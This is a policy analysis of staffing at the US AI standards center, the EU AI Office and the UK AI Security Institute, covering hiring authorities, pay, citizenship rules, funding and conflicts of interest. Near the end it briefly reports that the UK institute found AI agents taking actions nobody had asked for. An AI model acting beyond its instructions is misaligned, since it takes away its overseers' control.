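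Between 2014 and 2018, veterans made up 22% of agencies' direct hires and 50% of people hired through other competitive routes. The gap is a poor measure of unfairness because about half of the direct hires were nurses. In IT, women made up 28% of direct hires and 20% of people hired through the other routes.

### Who cannot apply

NIST requires US citizenship for employment at the center, even for direct hires. A Canadian researcher living in San Francisco could not work at the center's office there, though she could move to London and join the UK institute.

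It is unclear how many candidates this rule excludes, but the number could be large because AI laboratories recruit from all over the world. The obvious justification is that the center works closely with national security agencies. The UK institute also does security work, but it uses vetting to restrict who does particular tasks rather than excluding foreign researchers from the start.

### Four years at most, and perhaps only one

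Direct hire affects how quickly the center can appoint someone. Agencies may use it for temporary, fixed-term or permanent jobs, so it does not determine how long an appointment lasts. The center can extend the Frontier Assessment appointment up to four years without another competition.

Suppose the engineer started on 1 June 2026 and the center imposed the one-year trial period that its advert allows. The center could judge her on her performance and conduct, its own needs and goals, and the efficiency of the federal service. At the end of the year she would lose her job unless she received written certification that keeping her "advances the public interest". If certified, she could stay until June 2030 at the latest, if the four years run from her first day.

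Unusually, a limited-term employee's job ends by default, without anyone deciding to dismiss her. It could end because a manager failed to complete the renewal paperwork, which seems more likely at a center that keeps changing directors. She could also do excellent work and still have to leave after a year because the center's priorities had changed.

When the center was still the AI Safety Institute, NIST advertised similar jobs with the same four-year limit and a possible trial period, but without the certification rule. The newer terms are therefore riskier for recruits, although the hiring method is the same. Three of the 2026 adverts, for the Frontier Assessment, Agent Security and Partnerships teams, use identical wording on the trial period, so the center was not singling out one sensitive post.

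Four years is twice the usual term at the UK institute and is long enough for an engineer to test several generations of models. But a cautious candidate may care more that an official must approve an extension after the first 12 months. She may not want to move her family to Washington or give up unvested company shares without knowing whether she will get one.

If the center wants to keep her beyond the four years, OPM allows it to use direct hire again to appoint her permanently. It would first have to advertise the post and give full consideration to qualified veterans. She might have to compete with other applicants, as her British counterpart would, but without a formal ranking.

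### How much faster is direct hire?

Direct hire is probably faster than ordinary federal hiring, but it is hard to say by how much. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's survey, 14 of the 19 agencies said it made hiring more timely. These answers are the opinions of personnel chiefs who like the authority, not measurements of hiring time. Eight agencies said delays in security clearances were at least a slight hindrance, and six said the same of the requirement to advertise.

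The center has not published its hiring times, but the dates of individual adverts give a partial picture. NIST's *Open CAISI Position for an AI Research Scientist* ran from 4 to 29 December 2025. If the human resources office waited for the closing date before checking applications, those 25 days would take up nearly a third of OPM's current 80-day target for the average hire.

NIST can advertise for much less time than that. Its *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI)* (2025), a direct-hire job managing AI evaluations, was open for only six days that January. NIST probably chose to run the December advert for longer, perhaps to allow for the holidays, and this gave people outside government more chance to notice the job.

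Direct hire may also have lost some of its advantage. Federal rules once limited a manager hiring through an ordinary competition to the top three candidates, but since 2025 NIST has been able to send the manager any number of qualified candidates. An ordinary competition still has more steps than direct hire, because it involves veterans' preference and grouping applicants by quality, but the manager is now less likely to miss a good candidate.

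### The federal hiring drive

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 called for a government-wide drive to recruit AI specialists. On 29 December the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave agencies direct-hire authority for AI jobs from GS-9, a lower professional grade, to GS-15, the top of the ordinary scale. The authority covered IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers and some program analysts who design AI systems.

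The White House reported more than 150 hires by April 2024 and more than 200 by July. The July total averages about 22 hires a month across the whole federal government, including people in supporting roles. The totals do not show how many people were recruited through direct hire, or how many the agencies would have recruited anyway.

The executive order gave the center much of its early work, but the new hiring authority probably made little difference because NIST could already hire AI engineers quickly. OPM based the new authority on a critical hiring need, whereas the center's job adverts cite NIST's older finding of a severe shortage.

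President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but this did not end either hiring authority. OPM still lists the AI authority, which runs until the end of 2028 unless OPM withdraws it earlier, and NIST's own authority never depended on the order.

But the federal hiring freeze began on the same day, while applications for NIST's supervisory AI job were still open. Unless the job qualified for an exemption, NIST could not fill it, even though it still had direct-hire authority.

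The center resumed hiring under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which gave it 17 tasks, including national security testing and analysis of foreign models. In December 2025, NIST invited software engineers, AI researchers, and cyber and biosecurity experts to register their interest. The fields in the center's job adverts under the plan included cyber, biology and agent security. By the end of September 2026, the center had stopped hiring again.

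### How many people work at the center?

Public records contain only scattered information about the center's staffing. The center had seven announced leaders in April 2024, but that figure did not include all of its staff.

In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the American center. The institute had about 200 people at the time, so the center would have had fewer than 67. If Transformer was comparing only technical staff, of whom the institute had just over 100, the center would have had no more than about 35. A reasonable guess is 30 to 65 people, more likely in the upper half of that range because most such comparisons use total staff.

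In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called the center "tiny" and said staff had left, so headcount may have fallen since the summer. It is unclear from this evidence whether the center grew steadily after 2024 or shrank in 2025 and then recovered.

### Hiring rules or funded posts?

A lack of funded and approved posts probably limited hiring more than the hiring rules did. NIST has had direct-hire authority for AI engineers continuously since 2019, so changes in that authority cannot explain why the center started hiring, ran into the 2025 freeze, started again and then stopped.

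During the 2026 pause, the center told applicants that its teams were not hiring, which also suggests that it had no posts to offer. An employer with money but too few good applicants would normally keep advertising.

Money had been short from the beginning. In April 2024 Axios reported that NIST was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out key parts of Biden's order. Transformer put the center's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, which included the $10 million from Congress and that year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

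If an engineer costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, $15 million pays for 60 people, close to the top of the estimated range. That leaves nothing for computing. The loan also covers only two years, so the center would take a risk by using that money to hire people for four years.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to a story listed in FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year. His bill would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

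The hiring pause may have had other causes. The center had no permanent director and had just changed its name. The careers page was updated on 30 September, the last day of the federal fiscal year, when managers may not have known their next budget. Each vacancy also needed approval from a hiring committee. It is therefore difficult to tell whether the pause reflected a shortage of money or a decision not to spend it.

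The evidence also does not show that hiring rules were harmless. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from a think tank allied with Trump, criticises slow federal hiring and capped pay as well as the center's funding. Some engineers may have taken other jobs while their applications were being reviewed, and the citizenship rule excluded others. If the center received $20 million and still had empty posts a year later, the hiring rules, the pay or the terms of the job would become much more likely explanations.

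## Contract agents at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office recruited its first AI engineers as contract agents, an existing category of fixed-term staff in the EU institutions. The European Commission mostly applied its ordinary tests and pay scales, which also cover translators and accountants, whereas the UK institute negotiated special terms for its specialists.

### The three main kinds of staff

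Officials are permanent staff who normally enter through an EPSO competition. Temporary agents fill a vacant post for a set time or do highly specialised work. Contract agents add capacity in fields where the institutions have too few officials, or do administrative and manual jobs. The names are confusing because most contract agents also have temporary jobs. Seconded national experts, whom governments lend to the Commission, are a separate group.

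Temporary agents usually earn more than contract agents with similar experience, but outsiders find temporary posts harder to get. In December 2025 the Commission advertised for a communications team leader at the AI Office (European Commission, 2025). It gave priority to existing officials and to people who had already passed an EU competition, and would consider a temporary agent only if none of them was the best fit. A temporary agent's contract would last up to four years and could be extended once, by up to two years.

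The European Commission changed its rules on temporary agents during 2025. When it sought a legal team leader that spring, the default starting grade was AD5, the lowest for administrators, unless a competition in the field had set a different one (European Commission, 2025). Managers could offer AD6 or AD7 for reasons including labour market conditions, and AD8 in very exceptional circumstances. By December, the starting grade depended on qualifications and years of experience, although the Commission could still "exceptionally" grant a higher one. The maximum stay had also risen from five years to six.

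Contract agents at the AI Office can stay for six years at most. The office is a directorate of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and it hires them for "auxiliary tasks". Some contract agents elsewhere, hired under a different article of the staff rules, can eventually become permanent. The European Environment Agency, for example, can give them four years, renew for up to four more and then offer an indefinite contract.

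### The 2026 call for enforcement staff

In July 2026 the European Commission began looking for about 40 contract agents to help enforce the AI Act. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists four profiles: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists would build and run tests of general-purpose AI models and help investigate companies. Their profile covers ten kinds of expertise, including computer chip supply and attacking models to find their weaknesses.

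Applicants for these jobs had to be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory command of a second. English is an official language, so a German researcher who publishes in English would normally meet the language requirement. Applicants had to register in EPSO's CAST database, which holds candidates for contract jobs, and separately fill in the AI Office's form by midday on 8 September.

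Registering does not guarantee an interview. Whenever a post opens, the AI Office searches the registered applicants for the best matches. It may then invite them to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. The Commission cannot recruit applicants until they pass the test, but it does not have to offer a job to those who pass.

The posts are due to open during 2027, so an applicant could wait four to fifteen months after the deadline. Her first contract would last one year. At the European Environment Agency, contract agents at the same level serve nine months' probation. If the AI Office does the same, she would be on probation for three-quarters of that contract.

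The Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, which depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The European Parliament gave the 2027 budget final approval in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). It is unclear whether that budget pays for all 40 posts. The long-term budget would have to cover nearly all of a six-year stay.

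*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission had requested 38 additional AI Office staff for enforcement. These are probably the same posts, since the number, purpose and budget condition nearly match. An earlier plan was for 53 people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, and some of them would have run a scheme for trying out AI systems under supervision.

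### How experience sets pay

A contract agent's job determines her function group, and her years of professional experience after the minimum qualification determine her starting grade within it. She does not negotiate her salary, which depends on her group and grade. The European Environment Agency publishes the experience thresholds it uses, along with the EU pay scale from July 2024. The figures below are for the two function groups in the 2026 call.

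| Function group | Experience | Starting grade | Basic monthly salary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IV: specialists and legal officers | Under 5 years | 13 | €4,270 |
| IV | 5 to 17 years | 14 | €4,832 |
| IV | 17 years or more | 16 | €6,186 |
| III: paralegals | Under 5 years | 8 | €3,336 |
| III | 5 to 15 years | 9 | €3,774 |
| III | 15 years or more | 10 | €4,270 |

The EU normally updates its pay scales every year, so people hired in 2027 should start on somewhat higher pay. The AI Office may use slightly different thresholds, though outside estimates of pay in its first recruitment round also show a rise after five years.

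Contract agents pay an EU tax and a solidarity levy on their salaries instead of national income tax. Both are deducted at source. Agents who move to Belgium for the job may receive an expatriation allowance, and those with children may receive family allowances.

For the AI Office's first hiring round, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, estimated monthly take-home pay for a specialist moving to Brussels and living with a partner. The estimate was about €4,180 with two years' experience and about €4,670 with more than five. Having two children under six would raise the more experienced specialist's pay by €1,500, to €6,170, an increase about three times as large as the one for extra experience. The additional pay for parents is reasonable family policy, but it does little to attract young engineers without children.

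The favourable tax treatment narrows the pay gap with the UK institute. An engineer on the institute's lowest technical salary of £65,000 takes home roughly £4,000 a month before pension contributions, or about €4,600 at autumn 2025 exchange rates. That is close to the AI Office figure for an experienced specialist without children, but someone with more than five years' experience would probably start above the lowest level in London.

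### A specialist with a better offer

An engineer in Paris with a degree and six years of relevant experience might have an offer of €200,000 a year from an AI company. At the AI Office, she would start in function group IV, grade 14, on a basic salary of about €58,000.

The Commission can check that it has counted all her experience, but this will not raise her starting grade, because the next one requires 17 years. It can pay any allowances her circumstances justify and may cover some of her moving costs. It could also suggest a temporary-agent post, if one is open. That would probably pay more, but she would have to wait while the Commission considered officials and people who had passed competitions.

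Under the published grading rules, the company's offer does not affect her grade, and she must start on the lowest step of that grade. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, András Baneth, an EU staffing consultant, blamed rigid pay scales for the lack of flexibility. Even if the Commission could put her in grade 16, she would gain only about €16,000 a year. The UK institute could raise its offer by about £20,000 by placing her one level higher.

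The Commission has more control over how long a candidate waits than over her pay. A candidate who wants the public job and can afford the pay cut might value an interview next week more than another €5,000. The staff rules require her to pass a test, but they allow the AI Office to invite her to it without months of delay.

### What the recruitment rounds produced

The first call for technology specialists ran from 7 to 27 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). Applicants needed a master's degree and at least a year of technical experience. The Commission expected to interview them between late spring and autumn, so some could have waited half a year for an interview. It held a second round in July. The two rounds together brought in 27 specialists.

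The office's safety unit also attracted some well-qualified people. Its first member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller joined from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute.

The AI Office took about two years to reach the staff of more than 140 that the Commission announced in May 2024. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) presented this as the office's size on opening that June, but data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* put the team at more than 100 people a year after the launch. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that it had 145.

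Those 145 people work in six units, several of which promote AI research or its use in areas such as health. The compliance unit has 34 staff and the safety unit 38. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had earlier told Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit therefore probably has 20 to 40 technical specialists, compared with more than 100 at the UK institute.

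Several outsiders have called for a much larger team. The German MEP Axel Voss wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units, which now have 72 between them. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The office nevertheless sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, after gaining the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests are only weak evidence that it has enough specialists, because sending questions takes far less expertise than checking the answers. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised New York Times reporting that staff and budget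 constraints had hampered enforcement.

### Two senior posts left empty

The safety unit had no permanent head for its first 18 months. In December 2025, the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

The post of lead scientific adviser took longer to fill. The adviser guides the office's scientific work, particularly its testing of general-purpose models. Candidates had to be EU citizens with at least 15 years' professional experience, and applications closed on 13 December 2024. The basic salary was about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024).

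Euronews (2025) reported in May that the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty despite dozens of applications. The Commission also looked for a candidate among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few officials would have the right credentials, and that a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit other scientists.

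The European Commission chose an outsider as lead scientific adviser. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford in August 2026, about 20 months after applications closed. Abate specialises in verifying the behaviour of systems that involve chance, including AI, according to the university's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

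The contract-agent rules cannot explain these delays, because both posts were senior jobs outside that system.

### Why hiring was difficult

Low pay is a convincing explanation for the shortage of engineers, especially those with company offers. Transformer found AI Office jobs paying $55,000 to $120,000 in autumn 2025, far below company pay. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara pointed out that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Pay explains the adviser vacancy much less well, since that job offered at least €162,000 a year before allowances, was taxed at a low rate, and attracted plenty of applicants.

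There is more direct evidence that the office lost candidates because its hiring procedure was slow. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while waiting. Uuk gave no numbers and works for an organisation that wants stronger enforcement, but the account fits the 2024 timetable. The problem could easily recur in 2027, because good engineers who applied by September 2026 are unlikely to stay available for a year, particularly for a job that may never be funded.

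The citizenship rule excludes British, American and Indian researchers, even if they already work in Paris or Berlin, whereas the UK institute can hire most nationalities for technical jobs. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that there were very few AI specialists with EU nationality, even if the office had room for more staff. The language rule probably matters much less, because most European researchers know English in addition to their own language.

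An informal effort to balance nationalities may further narrow the choice of candidates. Transformer reported pressure to represent all 27 member states, which it said had slowed hiring. Baneth doubted that any formal rule existed and thought an unspoken political wish more likely. In its adverts, the Commission encourages applicants from 15 under-represented countries, but it promises to choose on merit and reserves no posts for them. This explanation is the hardest to test, since nobody would record nationality as the reason for rejecting a candidate. Any such balancing may also have done little harm, because the 15 countries include Germany and the Netherlands, which both have many AI researchers.

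Location is another obstacle, because all the new jobs are in Brussels. Pal said that Europe's AI specialists tended to prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam, or moved to the United States for higher pay. A one-year contract makes moving to Brussels harder to justify, especially for someone whose partner would also have to find a new job. The location is probably less of a problem for people who want to work on regulation, because many other employers in that field are in Brussels.

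These explanations also leave out funding. Transformer cited a budget of €46.5 million for the AI Office, less than half the UK institute's initial £100 million. The office's headcount in 2026 was also close to the figure the Commission had announced two years earlier, so its size partly reflects the Commission's plans. If the Commission had funded only 145 posts, more applicants would not have produced a team of 200.

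Slow hiring seems to be the most important cause of the office's recruitment difficulties that the Commission could fix by itself. Faster hiring would keep more applicants from dropping out, but it would not bring in people who need a private-sector salary or are not EU citizens.

### The case for the rules

The Commission makes decisions that apply to every EU country, so its staff need to be acceptable to all of them. Under the common rules, an engineer in Riga who has never met anyone from the AI Office takes the same kind of test as a former Commission trainee, and starts on the same grade if they have the same experience. Managers with more freedom would probably hire faster, but governments could argue over whose nationals got the best-paid jobs.

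The AI Office also has more power over companies than the UK institute does. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, so it would have reason to spend heavily on lawyers. They might question the lead investigator's independence if she had been hired without a common selection process, on a salary her manager had personally arranged. A standard test and a fixed grade make her independence harder to challenge.

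The AI Office puts many of its specialists on short contracts, which weakens this argument. A contract agent in her first year needs her managers to extend her contract, so she may be more reluctant than a permanent official to report an inconvenient finding or to disagree with them about a politically sensitive case.

The citizenship rule is harder to defend for technical work than for enforcement. It makes sense for the people who decide whether to fine a company, since they exercise public power on behalf of EU citizens. A Canadian engineer who measured how well a model could write malicious code would only supply evidence for that decision, and EU officials could check her results.

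The AI Office could treat applicants equally without a long wait. It could test everyone on the shortlist within a month of the deadline and hold interviews the following week for those who passed. The engineer in Riga would still have the same chance as everyone else and would be less likely to have taken another job.

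## Conflicts of interest and capture

Many of the people who can test a frontier AI model have worked or studied with the people who build them, and some will later want jobs at the same companies. Critics argue that these ties bias a testing body's findings in the companies' favour, and that rushed hiring makes the problem worse. The argument has four premises and fails if any of them is false.

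| Premise | Objection |
| --- | --- |
| Fast hiring draws on a small pool of people tied to AI companies and their funders | Slower hiring would draw on the same pool, because hardly anyone else can do the work |
| Those ties, or hopes of a later job, change what staff have reason to do | A company may most want to hire the tester who found the most flaws |
| Staff with changed incentives produce different findings | Colleagues check the work, and a danger that testers missed may come to light after release |
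| Existing safeguards do not stop this | Selling shares, standing aside from decisions and limits on later jobs deal with the worst conflicts |

### A small field

The pool of candidates is small. Jade Leung and Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI, Simon Möller came to the EU AI Office from Google, and Ian Hogarth had to sell shares in Anthropic. Donors with strong views about AI risk have paid for fellows in Washington.

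Fast hiring may not be the cause of these conflicts of interest. The AI Office used the Commission's standard tests and grades and still recruited from Google. A slower British hiring competition would probably have selected largely the same people, except any who took other jobs while waiting.

The UK institute's listed exceptions for fast hiring last 24 months, so recruits have to think about their next employer almost from the start, and AI companies are the obvious candidates. A permanent official could go decades without considering a job at one. A professor on loan has a university job to return to, which gives her less reason to please a company unless it funds her laboratory.

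Some ties also belong to the organisation itself, not to the individuals it hires. The AI Security Institute has announced a wider research partnership with Google DeepMind, a leading developer, so permanent staff would also have to stay on good terms with the company.

### Evidence from other regulators

AI testing bodies are too new and too small for a good statistical study of where their staff go when they leave. Researchers have studied American regulators for much longer, particularly in finance. They call the movement of people between government and industry the revolving door.

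deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study 196 were still at the SEC, 37 had gone to other employers, and 103 had joined private law firms, where they might defend the kind of company they used to pursue.

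On average, lawyers who left the SEC had been no softer on companies than their colleagues, and those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher. If they had gone easy on companies to win those jobs, their cases should have ended more mildly. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. Compared with joining the median firm, joining one at the 75th percentile for SEC defence work was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These firms probably want lawyers who have learned how the SEC builds a strong case by building some themselves.

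On some measures, however, lawyers bound for specialist firms got weaker results if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their next firm employed many former SEC staff. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were not systematically softer or tougher than the rest.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators to compare job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer of them should have left for industry when enforcement was strict, but more did. One explanation is that banks pay for people who understand the rules, which could give regulators a different bad incentive, to favour complicated rules.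 The researchers call their test somewhat naive and say it cannot rule out distortions on a smaller scale.

The best evidence for capture comes from a pay threshold in US ethics law. Federal employees whose basic pay reaches the threshold may not contact their old agency on behalf of a new employer for a year after they leave. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined records of 22 million federal employees and found unusual clusters of people paid just below the threshold in 35 agencies. They estimate that 31% of staff in those agencies held their pay down to avoid the ban, giving up about $11,000 each. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its cluster appeared only after the exemption ended.

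Those agencies also imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations than others, and the ones they imposed cost companies less. This part of the evidence is weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, the agencies may differ in other ways that explain the lighter rules.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also cite Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found that patent examiners grant more patents to firms that later hire them. This may be the most relevant result for AI testing, because model testers, like patent examiners, make technical judgements about the products of companies they could work for.

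Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) found that senior federal regulators who had moved between government and industry enforced rules more strictly. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) found the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

Companies seem to gain from hiring former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to their industry, on the day they announced such a hire. It is unclear whether investors valued the regulators' expertise or their contacts. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms. It found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left her agency within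 the past two years. The simpler contracts were then more likely to be renegotiated, at extra cost to the government.

I think this research strongly suggests that hopes of an industry job change people's behaviour, since they give up money to protect those hopes. It is much less clear whether they become more lenient. That probably depends on what the future employer wants and how many people can see the decision. An SEC lawyer's penalties are public, so a weak one could hurt her reputation, while few people look closely at a single patent.

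The SEC study also covers only cases that the agency chose to bring. *Revolving Regulators*, a report by the Project on Government Oversight, says the SEC's inspector general found cases in which the revolving door appeared to help firms avoid enforcement, including cases involving the bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme.

A study of later jobs would also miss officials who come to see things as the industry does. According to ProMarket, SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers and rarely with lawyers who sue companies on behalf of investors, so SEC lawyers may pick up the defence side's attitudes even without a job offer.

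### How far AI testing resembles bank supervision

Bank supervisors and AI testers both use confidential information to examine a few powerful companies, and both could earn more working for those companies. But the UK institute can test unreleased models only if developers allow it, while a bank cannot refuse its supervisor.

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share newly launched models with British testers until US officials had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Ross Kelly, 2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. By 12 October the UK government had regained access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,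 said he was "very confident" that testing would continue but that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

A company that can withhold its models doesn't need to influence individual testers, because the institute as a whole has a reason to avoid annoying its suppliers. That would be true even if every employee were a lifelong civil servant with no shares, so none of the safeguards on individual staff addresses the problem. The September dispute is only modest evidence of it, since the White House reportedly made its request so that American officials could go first, not because anyone disliked the institute's findings.

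The UK institute's lack of legal powers also changes which skills companies will pay for. Law firms hire SEC lawyers to defend clients against the SEC, but the institute cannot fine anyone, so companies don't need that kind of defence. AI companies do employ people to find flaws in their own models, and the institute's engineers have that skill. An engineer who gets round a company's safeguard in a way the company had missed gives that company a good reason to hire them.

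The incentives are worse for the managers who negotiate access, because a company may value them for their good relationships. So I would worry more about leaders than engineers, but deHaan and colleagues left senior leaders out of their study, so it offers no evidence on them.

The EU AI Office is closer to a bank supervisor because it has legal powers over companies. Companies facing an investigation are likely to value someone who knows how the office builds a case. If the SEC results apply to AI at all, they should apply best to the AI Office.

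### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford wrote the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA post.

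The government had already agreed to this. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told the Commons science committee in a letter that officials learned of the plan on 31 July. In August they settled on conditions, with the approval of the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards against ARIA's information being used to Anthropic's advantage.

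Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became known on 2 September. On 4 September the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to ministers that it created "a clear conflict of interest". On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, saying that he did not want his new job to become a distraction. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah still thought that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

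McDonald let him stay as chair until 6 November, on stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic in that period, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. In reply, McDonald gave no example but promised a review of how the department handles conflicts.

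ARIA funds research and does not test models for the government, so the case has little bearing on the UK institute's findings, but it is more relevant to recusal. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who stood aside whenever Anthropic might benefit could have missed a good part of the job. Officials had a month to consider this before the announcement and still thought the arrangement workable.

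### The objection to Paul Christiano

The complaint about Paul Christiano concerned his beliefs rather than his financial interests. In early 2024, before the Department of Commerce announced him as the US center's head of AI safety, VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, one of whom said managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff.

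The objectors feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, which gives priority to the distant future, would make the center less objective. Critics of these movements say they draw attention from present harms, such as bias and fraud, to catastrophes that may never happen.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the work President Biden's order had given NIST, which included chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He also sympathised with scientists who were used to careful measurement and now had to test for hypothetical dangers.

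The objection has some force, because someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe will probably choose different tests from someone who worries about discrimination. But capture means that staff go easy on companies, and a person with Christiano's reported views has good reason to look hard for dangerous abilities. Selling shares or stepping aside from decisions, the usual remedies for financial conflicts, would not stop beliefs from influencing the choice of tests. An agency can instead appoint people who disagree and publish its reasons for choosing which risks to test.

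### From the testing bodies to AI companies

The clearest documented move to an AI company is that of Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's founding director. She oversaw the agreements that let the center test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She now heads beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's staff biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*.

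The official joined a company she had negotiated with, which is the kind of move that critics of the revolving door object to, but there are innocent explanations. The center made agreements with both companies, she left two weeks after a change of president, and few employers outside the AI industry could use what she knew.

Moves out of the other two bodies are much harder to document. DSIT withholds the names of most staff below the senior civil service, so an engineer could leave the UK institute for an AI company without an official record linking the two jobs. Most known departures of prominent people have not been to companies. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from the UK institute to the EU AI Office. According to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts in September 2026, became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover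 Institution.

### Has anyone altered a finding?

None of these cases shows that anyone altered a published evaluation. Clifford's agency does not test models, the complaints about Christiano came before he started work, and Elizabeth Kelly's later job is not evidence that she softened a result. The UK institute has also reported findings that AI companies would probably not have chosen to publicise, including that agents took actions nobody had asked for.

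This is only weakly reassuring, because most of the influence a company might have would not involve altering a report. Testers decide which model to examine first, how many days to spend attacking it, and whether to call a weakness serious or moderate. Each choice can be defensible even if all of them favour the company. To check for this, an outsider would need the draft findings and the companies' comments on them, but the institute keeps much of its work private.

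The claim that conflicts of interest have changed published findings is therefore unproven, but it seems plausible to me that they could influence choices outsiders never see.

### Which safeguard fits which device

| Safeguard | Where it works best | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of interests | Exceptions and direct hire, where a recruit may own shares her managers do not know about | Friendships, and hopes of a later job |
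| Divestment (selling shares) | An outside chair with investments | Someone on loan, who cannot sell her usual employer |
| Recusal (standing aside) | A borrowed expert tied to one organisation | Conflicts that touch most of the job |
| Limits on later jobs | Fixed-term staff, and leaders who negotiate with companies | Private advice to a new employer; a strict limit may also put off recruits |

The US has the most detailed rules on financial conflicts of interest. CAISI requires its direct hires to file financial reports. Federal rules also bar employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, including matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. The ban does not cover employees who hope to work for a company but are not negotiating with it.

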